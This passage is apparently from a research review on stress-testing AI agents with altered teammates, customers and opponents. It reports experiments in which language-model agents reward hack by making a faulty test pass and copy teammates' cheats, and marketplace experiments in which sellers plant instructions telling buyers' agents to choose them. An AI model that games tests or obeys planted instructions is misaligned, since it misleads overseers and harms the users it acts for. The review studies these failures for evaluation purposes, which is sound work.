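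Another way to prevent drift is to show agents something a bad teammate has already done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in most of its 17 experiments, which together used 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. A recording can't react to the agents being tested, which is usually a drawback, but it matters little here because the teammate has already handed in its work.

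Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. To stay honest, an agent had to either point out the fault or hand in a correct solution and accept failing that one test. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

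In most experiments, agents could open a file showing their teammates' code from the previous round. The file usually labeled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and other code as rejected. Vaid used only GPT-5.6-luna in the first 14 experiments and brought in other models for the last three.

| Experiment | What Vaid varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lone agents saw no cheat or a working cheat from an unnamed source | 4 of 60 cheated with none in view, 12 of 60 with one |
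| 2 | Live teams of 4 and 16 worked for three rounds | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, 4% after seeing only honest work |
| 3 | Labels on a planted cheat; a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | With no cheat in view, 30 of 68 cheated with the sentence, 4 of 68 without it |
| 4 | The cheat appeared as a teammate's work or the agent's own earlier attempt | 84 of 84 copied the teammate, 72 of 84 copied themselves |
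| 5 | One change to a record with an accepted cheat | 81 of 84 copied it; 74 without labels, 68 without the sentence about acceptance |
| 6 | Chat messages about an unlabeled cheat | 54 of 84 cheated with no message, 53 if the cheater endorsed it, 18 after an honest warning |
| 7 | A new problem in the same conversation | 70% cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier, 32% if not |
| 8 | A warning about a cheat with or without an accepted label | 82% cheated with the label, 20% without it |
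| 9 | A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | Copying fell from 96% to 68% |
| 10 | Zero, one or two warnings about one unlabeled cheat | 61, 12 and 2 of 80 cheated |
| 11 | A new problem for a new agent with only the earlier agent's notes | 39% cheated if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat, 32% if not |
| 12 | An AI reviewer accepted or rejected the code | It approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated |
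| 13 | An empty record or six honest teammates who failed the faulty test | 0% cheated with an empty record, 14% after seeing the failures |
| 14 | Networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater | 44% cheated with a cheating neighbor, 2% without one |
| 15 | Other models | Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated |
| 16 | Zero to three accepted cheats | For GPT-4.1, 9% cheated with none, 86% with one, 94% with three |
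| 17 | One edit to the accepted record | For GPT-4.1, a note admitting that the test was faulty cut cheating from 86% to 44% |

### Why it matters who chooses the teammate

The 94 and 4 percent in Experiment 2 come from live teams, in which Vaid did not control who saw a cheat. Such a gap could appear even if agents had no influence on each other. Suppose half of the problems are easy to cheat on and 90 percent of agents cheat on them, while 5 percent cheat on the rest. Each agent decides independently whether to cheat and sees the work of three teammates on the same problem. Nearly everyone whose problem is easy to cheat on will see a cheat, but only about 14 percent of the others will. As a result, 79 percent of agents who see a cheat will cheat themselves, compared with 5 percent of those who don't see one.

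We can write this problem as an equation. Let Y₁ be 1 if an agent would cheat after seeing a cheat and 0 if it wouldn't, and let Y₀ be the same for an agent that hasn't seen one. Writing E for an average, the observed gap between the two groups is:

E(Y₁ | saw) − E(Y₀ | did not see) = E(Y₁ − Y₀ | saw) + [E(Y₀ | saw) − E(Y₀ | did not see)]

The first term on the right is the effect of seeing the cheat. The term in brackets is how much more the agents who saw it would have cheated than the other agents, even if they had not seen it. In the example, the effect is zero, so the term in brackets equals the whole gap.

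Random assignment makes the term in brackets zero on average, because which agents see the cheat doesn't depend on their problems or inclinations. Vaid's planted records have much the same effect, because Vaid decided what each agent would see, typically ran every problem equally often in each condition, and used fresh copies of the same model. Any difference between conditions beyond chance must then come from the record.

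These experiments confirm that a teammate's cheating causes agents to cheat more, but the effect is smaller than Experiment 2 suggests. In Experiment 16, one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent, an increase of 52 percentage points, compared with 90 in Experiment 2. The rate rose by 77 points for GPT-4.1 and 41 for GPT-5.6-terra. GPT-5.6-luna's starting rate was probably high because of the sentence about acceptance, which alone made many agents cheat in Experiment 3.

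This comparison is hard to make for incidents outside an experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were looking for good techniques and found fraudulent mathematical proofs in a shared library, which automatically stored every proof the checker accepted. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a message board. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the other agents influenced them.

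### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat could affect an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed, or by showing it how to cheat. Vaid's results support both explanations. Agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled accepted, which suggests they took the label as permission. But most also copied it when it was labeled rejected, and about a third cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, since the code still showed them how to pass the test. Rejecting bad work therefore solves only part of the problem if other agents can still read it, though Vaid did not test removing it.

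Warnings from honest agents worked well when they appeared in the team's chat before the cheat was accepted. The same warning was much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, and a note in the record barely helped.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat that had been accepted, so models don't always copy a bad teammate. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and cites another team's finding that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the task.

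### Networks of 256 agents

In Experiment 14, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. None of the code was labeled as accepted.

The 44 and 2 percent figures from this experiment have the same weakness as those from the live teams. Vaid planted the original cheater but did not choose which other agents cheated, so agents with cheating neighbors may have differed in other ways. The problem the networks worked on clearly mattered, since on one of the two, none of the 3,055 agents cheated despite the planted cheater.

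On the other problem, cheating rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the planted honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12 percent. Vaid decided which networks received warnings, so this comparison is better evidence that what agents hear from each other affects how many cheat. Some agents also cheated before any neighbor had. One reason may be that they saw honest teammates fail the faulty test, which raised cheating in Experiment 13.

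### Fast sellers and dishonest sellers

In a market, a dishonest seller affects buyers directly and can also take business from honest sellers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates markets for restaurants and building contractors. A language model acts for each customer, who wants certain items and amenities at a low price. The model searches for businesses, exchanges messages with the models representing them, receives offers and pays for one.

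The buyers strongly preferred whichever offer arrived first, choosing it 60 to 100 percent of the time depending on the model and market. They rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer in some conditions. Even GPT-4.1, the most willing to consider later offers, took the first 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent in the contractor market. The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of their position in the list.

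Taking the first offer can hurt customers only if the offers differ in quality, and the evidence that it does hurt them is indirect. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that customers contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. A direct test would have the worst seller answer first.

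They also had sellers put false or manipulative text in their descriptions, using five tactics:

- **Fake credentials**, such as a Michelin listing.
- **Fake popularity**, such as a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- **Fear of competitors**, such as a warning about contaminated food at nearby restaurants.
- **A planted instruction** telling buyers' agents always to choose this business.
- **A planted emergency notice** claiming that named rivals had closed because of disease or were under criminal investigation.

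The buyers' models differed widely in how often they paid the manipulative seller:

| Buyer's model | Credentials, popularity and fear | Planted instructions and notices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Emergency notice had some effect in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments | Often captured all payments |
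| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially for credentials and popularity | Often captured all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially for credentials and popularity | Often captured all payments |
| Qwen3-14B | Rarely paid anyone | Rarely paid anyone |

Qwen3-14B often failed to complete a purchase, so its low payments to manipulative sellers don't show that it resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well against the dishonest sellers but was among the worst at waiting for a second offer, so a test with only one kind of seller would have missed this difference. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on both tests.

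### Sellers that cheat without instructions

Sellers in a simulated market may cheat even when the tester hasn't planted a dishonest one. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Each seller secretly chose to make a good or a poor product and decided how to advertise it. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then leave a rating.

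A seller earned $4 on a good product, $1 on a poor one sold honestly and $6 on a poor one advertised as good. A buyer deceived this way lost $4. Nobody told the sellers to cheat, but an average of 45.8 of the 357 sales in each run were poor products advertised as good.

The researchers then let sellers back their claims with an $8 deposit. A deceived buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and receive the deposit. If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims, a cheating seller who posts a deposit earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars per sale, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale whenever *p* is above ¼. Counterfeits fell to an average of 14.0 out of 462 sales, and buyers gained nearly twice as much overall. Deposits were optional, so sellers could still cheat without posting one.

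This experiment changed the market's rules rather than its members, but it matters for testers who hope to get realistic dishonesty without scripting it. The number of counterfeits varied widely between runs. When Lei and colleagues let sellers communicate and introduced messages about financial pressure, counterfeits in the market with only ratings fell to between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, fewer than in the original experiment's market with deposits. A tester using such sellers should therefore count the false claims buyers faced before concluding that the buyers coped well.

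### How a team's structure limits the damage

In some teams, every agent relies on the work of the one before it. In others, an agent checks the work and sends mistakes back. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, introduced 15 kinds of fault into three existing teams of language-model agents:

- **MetaGPT** writes code in a fixed sequence of steps. Its members can all read a shared pool of messages.
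- **Table-Critic** answers questions about tables. One agent answers, another judges the answer, and others help correct mistakes.
- **Camel** shops online through a conversation between two agents, one instructing and the other carrying out the task.

The researchers took the tasks each team normally solved and measured the share it still solved with the fault. When they corrupted a plan with errors such as circular steps or nonexistent tools, MetaGPT solved only 44 percent of those tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 56 percent with GPT-5. Table-Critic still solved more than 89 percent with either model, because later agents could find and repair the error.

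When important information was missing from a message, MetaGPT kept more than 90 percent of its successes, compared with about 67 percent for Camel, because MetaGPT's members could look up the missing details in the shared pool. Which structure is more robust therefore depends on what the faulty member does.

Some of the 15 faults are not counterpart perturbations. Making the user's request vague or contradictory is an input perturbation. Rewriting one agent's output before another reads it is closer to adding a bad teammate. For the "blind trust" fault in Table-Critic, the researchers put errors in the first agent's reasoning and also told the judge to trust that agent without checking. That instruction changes the judge itself, which a counterpart test would hold fixed.

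With this fault, Table-Critic kept 70.6 percent of its successes using DeepSeek-V3 but only 6.3 percent using GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 usually obeyed the instruction not to check, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and caught the errors. Because GPT-5 was instructed not to check, its lower score doesn't show that it is worse at spotting a bad teammate.

Jia and colleagues conclude that teams that check and revise their work tolerate faults better than teams that work in a fixed sequence. This is plausible, but each of their three teams did a different kind of task, and a mistake in a table answer may be easier to repair than a mistake in a program. To isolate the effect of structure, a tester would need to give the same task, models and faulty member to teams that differ only in how they are organized.

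## Which failures appear only when the other agents change

Testing an agent with different counterparts is worth the extra effort mainly when it finds failures that simpler tests miss. An agent that fails with a new counterpart may be fragile in general. For example, a customer-service agent that breaks down with a talkative customer might also break down when a tool returns garbled data, in which case the developer could have found the problem without varying the customer.

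### Can altered inputs reproduce any failure?

One can argue that no failure requires a changed counterpart, because an agent chooses each action from its history of observations and past actions, and everything a counterpart does reaches it as an observation. If a talkative customer leads an agent to leave a booking unfinished, a tester could save the customer's messages and the tool outputs and replay them to the agent in the same order. Apart from any randomness in the agent, it would leave the booking unfinished again, with no customer present.

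The argument holds for the agent's actions, but not always for its score. The corridor robot that always steps right ignores its camera. If a tester feeds it images of a partner stepping left while the real partner steps right, the two still pass each other and score 1. The robot gets stuck only when a partner is physically in its way. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) makes a similar point about teams with a secretly compromised member. That member's actions change the shared situation directly, so filtering out corrupted messages can't undo the harm.

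Even when the agent's own actions are at fault, the inputs that expose the failure are hard to find because they depend on what the agent does. If an agent has two possible replies at each of ten turns, the conversation can go 1,024 ways, and a fixed script of customer messages will fit only some of them. For example, a complaint about an ignored question makes no sense if the agent answered it. A simulated customer that reads the replies can respond sensibly in every case. An agent with no randomness would follow only one path through a given script, but a tester who doesn't know that path in advance still has to write the script one reply at a time, as a simulated customer does.

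Once someone has found a failure, it is often easy to reproduce. After the cyclic attack on KataGo became known, researchers could start games from board positions that already contained a ring. Finding the weakness was the hard part. Saying that a failure appears "only" when the other agents change therefore describes what tests find in practice.

### A three-part test

To support this claim, a tester can put the same frozen agent through three conditions:

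1. With its usual counterpart c₀, the agent does well, so U(a, c₀) is high.
2. With altered inputs and the same counterpart, it still does well, so U(a∘n, c₀) stays close to U(a, c₀) for every alteration *n* that the tester tries.
3. With a changed counterpart *c*, it does badly, so U(a, c) is low, although some other agent does well with *c*.

The corridor robot's failure to pass a partner that steps left meets all three conditions, since a robot that watches its partner can pass it. Failure to pass a partner that blocks the whole corridor would not count.

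The input condition tests only the alterations it includes. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent can withstand one change to its observations and fail under another, and that equal amounts of numerical noise in observations and actions are not necessarily equally severe. A tester should therefore list the alterations and their strength instead of calling the agent robust to input changes in general. Showing that a score did not fall also takes many runs. With 100 runs and a true success rate of 90 percent, the measured rate can easily be six points too high or too low by chance.

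### What input perturbations find

A tester can learn a lot by changing an agent's inputs while leaving the other agents unchanged. *AgentPerturb* (Xu et al.) took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and made 12 altered versions of every task. Each version removes, adds or falsifies information in one of four kinds of input. On the office tasks, the losses ranged from 2.5 percent of the original score for Kimi-K3 to 46.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 4.4 percent, although the two DeepSeek models are almost equal on a general capability index. Kimi-K3 did worse on the software-tool tasks, where it lost 28.1 percent.

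The team then read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. The model expressed no doubt about its information or its answer in 27 of them, and it did not suspect in any of the 30 that an instruction, document or tool output had been wrong from the start. An agent this trusting would probably believe a dishonest counterpart too, so input tests, which are easy to run, may catch some of the failures that dishonest sellers and teammates cause.

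Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, changed websites instead. They built 10 sites with 149 tasks and tested eight models on the ordinary version of each site and on six disrupted versions. The table gives the average share of checkpoints that the models passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly:

| Version of the website | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54% |
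| Cluttered or misleading page code | 50% |
| Distorted layout | 46% |
| Clicks and typing sometimes fail | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some items need a double click, with a notice | 31% |
| Some items need a double click, without a notice | 26% |

People passed every checkpoint in all seven versions. The models coped fairly well with ugly pages but badly with a new rule that a single click only selected an item. Without the notice, they had to work out the rule from how the site responded, much as a cook has to work out what a partner is doing. This version changes how the website reacts as well as what the agent sees, so it isn't purely an input perturbation. But a website is not another agent, so testers can expose at least some failures to learn from feedback without using one.

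Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and on airline tasks from τ-bench. They made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, changed the names and formats of data, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the instructions. Most models lost little performance from the tool faults or the new formats, but the effect of paraphrasing varied widely between models. The airline tasks include a simulated customer, but the researchers did not test changes in its behavior.

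### When the altered input is a customer's message

Edits to a user's message are the hardest to classify. On the software-tool tasks in *AgentPerturb*, removing information from the request hurt performance far more than any of the other 11 edits. The agent had to ask a simulated user for the missing fact, so the drop may be partly a failure to interact with that user.

A change to messages can be treated as an input perturbation if the tester could make it without knowing what the agent has done. Typos and missing details fit this description. A customer who complains only when the agent ignores a question is following a different policy, since the tester can't know in advance where to insert the complaint.

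*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests changes to an agent's input. The researchers used a language model to make customers' messages vague, contradictory, repetitive or off-topic, and separately corrupted the output of tools. Corrupted tool output generally did more harm. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 81 percent of the *τ²-Bench* tasks normally, 72 percent with altered messages and 61 percent with corrupted tool output. The researchers suggest that a model can often guess what a garbled message means but can't guess a fact that a tool failed to return.

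This seems to conflict with the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that tool faults do little harm. But they injected faults at random, whereas *AgentNoiseBench* tuned its noise to do as much damage as possible to a reference model, so studies of "tool noise" can test very different things.

An input test that adds off-topic messages can leave out how the customer reacts to the agent's reply. In one example from *AgentNoiseBench*, a customer asking about baggage adds questions about airline meals and aisle seats. Shim and colleagues created talkative customers who also complain if the agent ignores them. Testing the same models with both kinds of customer would show how much of the damage comes from the distraction and how much from the complaints.

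### Studies that changed both inputs and teammates

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran all three conditions on teams in the video game StarCraft II. They trained the teams with two standard methods, QMIX and MAPPO, to fight the game's hardest built-in opponent. For the input condition, they slightly changed what the units observed, using the team's own neural networks to calculate which changes would make the best action look worse. For the counterpart condition, they took over one unit and trained it as a traitor, leaving its teammates' policies unchanged.

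| Team | Normal wins | Wins with altered observations | Wins with a traitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, 5 units | 31 of 32 | 3 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| MAPPO, 5 units | 32 of 32 | 21 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| QMIX, 11 units | 32 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| MAPPO, 11 units | 32 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

The teams also failed when their observations were altered, so a changed teammate is not the only way to expose these failures. The five-unit MAPPO team comes closest to a failure that only a changed teammate exposes, since it won most of its games with altered observations and none with a traitor. But the traitor was trying to make its own side lose, and the four loyal units may have had no way to beat five enemies while a teammate sabotaged them.

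Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using 18 tasks that involved controlling robot hands, small drones, traffic lights and power grids. They froze each trained team, then either altered what its members observed or mixed random or harmful moves into the actions of one or all members. Teams that coped well with altered observations did not reliably cope with bad moves. Teams trained with a method called MADDPG held up better against bad moves, while those trained with MAPPO or a related method held up better against altered observations.

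This is good evidence that an input test can't replace a counterpart test. The paper slightly overstates its result when it describes the two kinds of robustness as uncorrelated, because its statistical test shows only that correlations between the two kinds are lower than correlations within each kind. Li and colleagues also scored whole teams, including the members whose moves they had corrupted, so the results don't show how well the unaffected members responded.

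The earlier cases give less complete evidence. Gleave and colleagues came close to the input condition by hiding the usual blocker's movements from the runner, but the runner then did worse and so did not clearly pass. Knott and colleagues varied the partner and the state of the kitchen, but changing the kitchen's state is different from altering what the agent sees. Jia and colleagues altered both users' requests and messages between team members, but they also measured the success of whole teams. The main experiments on Go, simulated traffic and simulated customers changed the counterparts without a matching set of input perturbations. No one appears to have run a full three-part test on language-model agents with a counterpart that responds.

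### Six ways a new counterpart can cause failure

The case for changing the other agent is strongest when failures come from clashing habits. An agent can see its partner perfectly and still do the wrong thing, as when a kitchen agent that expected both cooks to walk clockwise met one that walked the other way. For the corridor robot, the need for a changed partner follows logically. For trained agents, the evidence comes from experiments that did not include a condition with altered inputs. Still, adding noise to the inputs is unlikely to reveal a habit that works well with every familiar partner.

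There is also strong evidence that trained opponents can find weaknesses that ordinary play misses, such as KataGo's failure to save a ring of stones. Agents can share such weaknesses. In *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adversaries trained against one robot policy also lowered the rewards of other policies, occasionally by more than an adversary trained against those policies did. The evidence doesn't settle whether a trained opponent was necessary to find KataGo's weakness, because a direct search through board positions might eventually have found it.

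It is much less clear that agents fail because they can't infer a partner's type from its past behavior. Some of the hand-written kitchen tests are meant to test this ability, but a planner with almost no memory passed most of them, so a low score could have other causes. The double-click websites suggest that a similar problem can arise without a partner.

An agent can also provoke the behavior it then handles badly. The impatient customers in the study by Shim and colleagues may get angry when the agent reports a failure, or when it still hasn't finished after receiving all the information it needs. Each new delay or failure makes anger more likely, and once angry, the customer stays angry. The researchers think agents responded by apologizing so much that they delayed the task further and made customers angrier.

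A fixed list of messages can't reproduce this loop, because the timing of the anger depends on the agent. It is less certain that the loop caused the losses. Success also fell more for three models that apologized a lot, but a comparison of five models can't separate the effect of apologizing from other differences. To check this, a tester could send the same angry messages at fixed points, whatever the agent does. If the agent did just as badly, the loop would not be needed to explain the loss.

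The bargaining tests suggest that models overreact to friendliness or pressure, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A tester could look for this by rewriting a scripted seller's messages without changing its prices. So even if the effect is real, it is a poor example of a failure that only a new bargaining policy can expose.

The evidence that agents copy a cheating teammate is much stronger, since Vaid planted the cheats and controlled which agents saw them. But most of those cheats were in saved files, so a tester could find the same weakness without a live teammate by editing a document in the agent's context. Measuring how far the cheating spreads does require live teammates, because each agent that copies a cheat gives its neighbors another one to copy.

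## How to choose the counterparts for a test

The choice of counterparts can determine which agent looks best. For example, driving planners ranked differently when the simulated traffic imitated recorded driving than when it followed a formula. Testers mostly use one of four rules. They sample counterparts in proportion to expected use, cover distinct types evenly, pick the counterparts from a plausible set against which the agent does worst, or use counterparts that the agent never met in training.

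### Two agents under four rules

Suppose two customer-service agents face three types of customer. The success rates and shares here are hypothetical:

| | Patient customers | Hurried customers | Deceptive customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Agent A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Agent B | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The better agent depends on the rule:

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
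|---|---|---|
| In proportion to expected use | 0.893 | 0.750 |
| Equal weight for each type | 0.667 | 0.733 |
| Worst case | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Held-out type: deceptive customers | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Held-out type: hurried customers | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Sampling in proportion to use lets a company estimate how often the agent will succeed with the customers it expects. But agent A's weakness is easy to miss in the average, because it lowers the average by only 0.007. In a million conversations, A would still fail in about 8,000 with deceptive customers. The average also counts all failures equally, though a fraudulent refund may cost far more than an unanswered question.

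Equal weights show how broad an agent's ability is. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, describes equal weights as common practice in that field. But the result depends on how the tester divides counterparts into types. If the tester splits patient customers into three types, such as new, returning and business customers, there are five types in total, and Agent A then leads by 0.76 to 0.74, although neither agent has changed.

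The worst-case score shows whether any plausible counterpart causes serious trouble. It doesn't account for how common that counterpart is, so an agent could score below B because of a customer who appears once in a million conversations. Chance also lowers the lowest measured score. If an agent's true success rate is 75 percent with each of ten counterparts, and the tester runs 20 episodes with each, the lowest measured rate will average about 60 percent.

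Testing an agent with held-out counterparts, which it did not meet in training, shows whether it can handle unfamiliar agents or has only learned the habits of its training partners. The rule of using held-out counterparts determines where counterparts come from, so a tester can combine it with any of the other three rules. The results are misleading when the held-out counterparts are too similar to the training partners or unlike any the agent will meet.

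### Thirty thousand episodes for one meeting

If one counterpart in 10,000 belongs to a certain type, the chance of meeting at least one in *n* independent episodes is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.95 gives:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

A single episode with a given type of counterpart is weak evidence, because an agent that fails half the time with that type has an even chance of passing. If the type appears in about one in 10,000 episodes, a tester who samples counterparts in proportion to use would need about a million episodes to see it 100 times.

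If a type of counterpart has a share of only 0.0001, a tester can run 100 episodes with it on purpose and multiply its average score by 0.0001 when calculating the overall average. This takes far fewer episodes than sampling counterparts at random until the type has appeared 100 times. The multiplication is a simple case of the importance weights used in traffic simulation. The method works only if the tester knows that the type exists, can build it and can estimate its share.

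### Melting Pot: counterparts the developer never sees

In Melting Pot, developers can train their agents in a game as much as they like, but they never see the counterparts in the test. Leibo and colleagues created these counterparts in three steps:

1. **Specification.** A designer decides how the counterpart should behave and rewards it for matching events in the game, such as eating an apple. Short programs combine simple behaviors into more complex ones. In a game about a polluted river, for example, one counterpart cleans only if other players are cleaning.
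2. **Training.** Counterparts usually train alongside others that are likely to resemble the agents under test, so that they will still behave as intended when they meet those agents.
3. **Checking.** Each candidate plays 10 to 30 episodes with other counterparts. The researchers reject it if it doesn't do what they trained it to do.

The hidden counterparts exposed a weakness that did not show in training scores. In two of the games, some agents trained to raise the whole group's score did about as well in training as agents trained to raise their own score. But they did much worse in the tests, in some cases not far above random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them.

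*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 test scenarios. A later contest showed that a developer can do well on hidden counterparts without building a cooperative agent. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyzed entries from 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, which put new counterparts in familiar games. The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and the winner reportedly used rules written for particular games.

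The Concordia contest applied the same approach to language-model agents and also changed the settings. Smith and colleagues report that several participants' agents scored markedly higher during development than in the final evaluation. This suggests that the agents were overfitted to the development scenarios, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar counterparts caused the drop, since the final scenarios also varied the time, place and number of players. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by testing new teammates and new kitchen layouts separately.

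### ZSC-Eval: partners that need different responses

Hidden counterparts may not be varied. For example, two cooks may take different routes to the onions but both need a partner who handles the dishes, so testing an agent with both measures the same skill twice.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, address this in two stages, mainly in Overcooked. They first train a large pool of candidate partners with different preferences. Each candidate receives the reward:

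r_w = r + w · φ

Here *r* is the ordinary game reward, φ records which events have just happened, and *w* sets how much each event adds to or subtracts from the candidate's reward. For instance, a candidate might get extra reward for picking up dishes. The researchers limit the number and size of these bonuses and penalties and keep *r* in the formula, so that candidates still have an incentive to finish the task. They train each candidate together with a partner that learns an approximate best response to it.

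The second stage selects candidates whose best responses differ. The researchers count the events in each best response and put the counts in a list, θ. The similarity between candidates *i* and *j* is K_ij = θ_i · θ_j, and the researchers look for the group whose table of similarities has the largest determinant. For two candidates whose lists are scaled to length 1, the determinant is 1 − s², where *s* is their similarity. It is 0 if the two best responses are identical and 1 if they have no events in common. The researchers then add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected candidates.

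An agent's score with partner *c* is its raw score, U(a, c), divided by the raw score of *c*'s best response. If the best response earns 80 points with a clumsy partner, an agent that earns 60 gets 0.75, so it isn't penalized for the partner's clumsiness. Wang and colleagues summarize the results by averaging only the middle half of the scores, which makes the summary stable but unsuitable for finding rare failures. With one score for each of 12 partners, an agent's three lowest scores could all fall to zero without changing the summary.

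The strongest evidence for the method is a comparison with human partners. The researchers ranked five training methods in two kitchens and measured how closely each ranking matched the one from human partners, with 1 meaning that they were identical:

| Partners in the test | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
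| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With five methods, 0.90 means that two methods next to each other in the ranking swapped places. The agreement is impressive, but it was measured for only five methods in two kitchens. Someone also has to list the events that partners might care about, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no such list is likely to be complete.

This kind of selection is still in use. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, chooses 12 partners from pools of 24 or 60. *JaxAHT* builds on the approach with hand-written teammates, trained teammates and teammates based on human play. It also uses a separate group of teammates for tuning, so that developers don't adjust their agents to the ones in the final test. No training method was best at every task. COLE, which was often the weakest, did best with teammates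 trained by a standard method, so a suite with more of them would have ranked it higher.

Some agents under test also beat the supposed best responses. If the true best score in the example above is 100 points instead of 80, the agent's score should be 0.6, not 0.75. The researchers raised their estimates to the highest scores they had seen, but an even better response may exist.

### MADRID: a search for many different failures

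ZSC-Eval selects partners independently of the agent under test. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) instead searches for the weaknesses of one particular agent. Its method, MADRID, also requires variety, because an ordinary search might keep finding the same weakness.

They applied it to TiZero, a program that learned simulated football over 45 days of training. The search divides the field into 160 areas by the position of the ball and uses 51 opponents: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three programs that come with the game. Each combination of area and opponent has a slot that can hold one starting position. The search then repeats these steps:

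1. Pick a saved starting position and its opponent.
2. Move the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. Measure how badly TiZero handles the new position.
4. Save the new position if its slot is empty or holds a less damaging one.

The measure in step 3 is regret:

regret = V(c, a) − V(a, a)

Here *a* is TiZero and *c* is the opponent. V(x, y) is 1 if *x* scores against *y*, −1 if *y* scores, and 0 if neither does. The regret is therefore 1 if the opponent scores against TiZero from a position where TiZero would not have scored against itself. The researchers average this over four runs.

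In about 90 percent of the saved positions, a nominally weaker opponent did better than TiZero did when it took the opponent's place. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also defended poorly against an opponent who ran slowly with the ball, because its players kept trying to block instead of tackling.

The slow runner exposes a weakness against a type of counterpart, but MADRID only changes starting positions and chooses opponents from a fixed list. It also can't show how often TiZero fails, since TiZero was better than all 51 opponents from random positions. The regret values are probably somewhat too high, because each slot keeps the highest of many estimates, each based on only four runs. A tester should rerun the saved positions before reporting results.

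The same search could vary counterparts directly. For the scripted bargainers, the slots could represent different opening prices and speeds of concession, and each slot could hold the bargainer that a model does worst against. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) similarly searches for varied strategies for both pursuers and evaders in a chasing game.

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) argue that stress tests with simulated people should cover the full range of human traits instead of matching the most common ones. They use a search to improve a program that writes descriptions of people. In each round, a language model answers questionnaires as 25 of these people, and the search keeps the programs whose people give the most varied answers.

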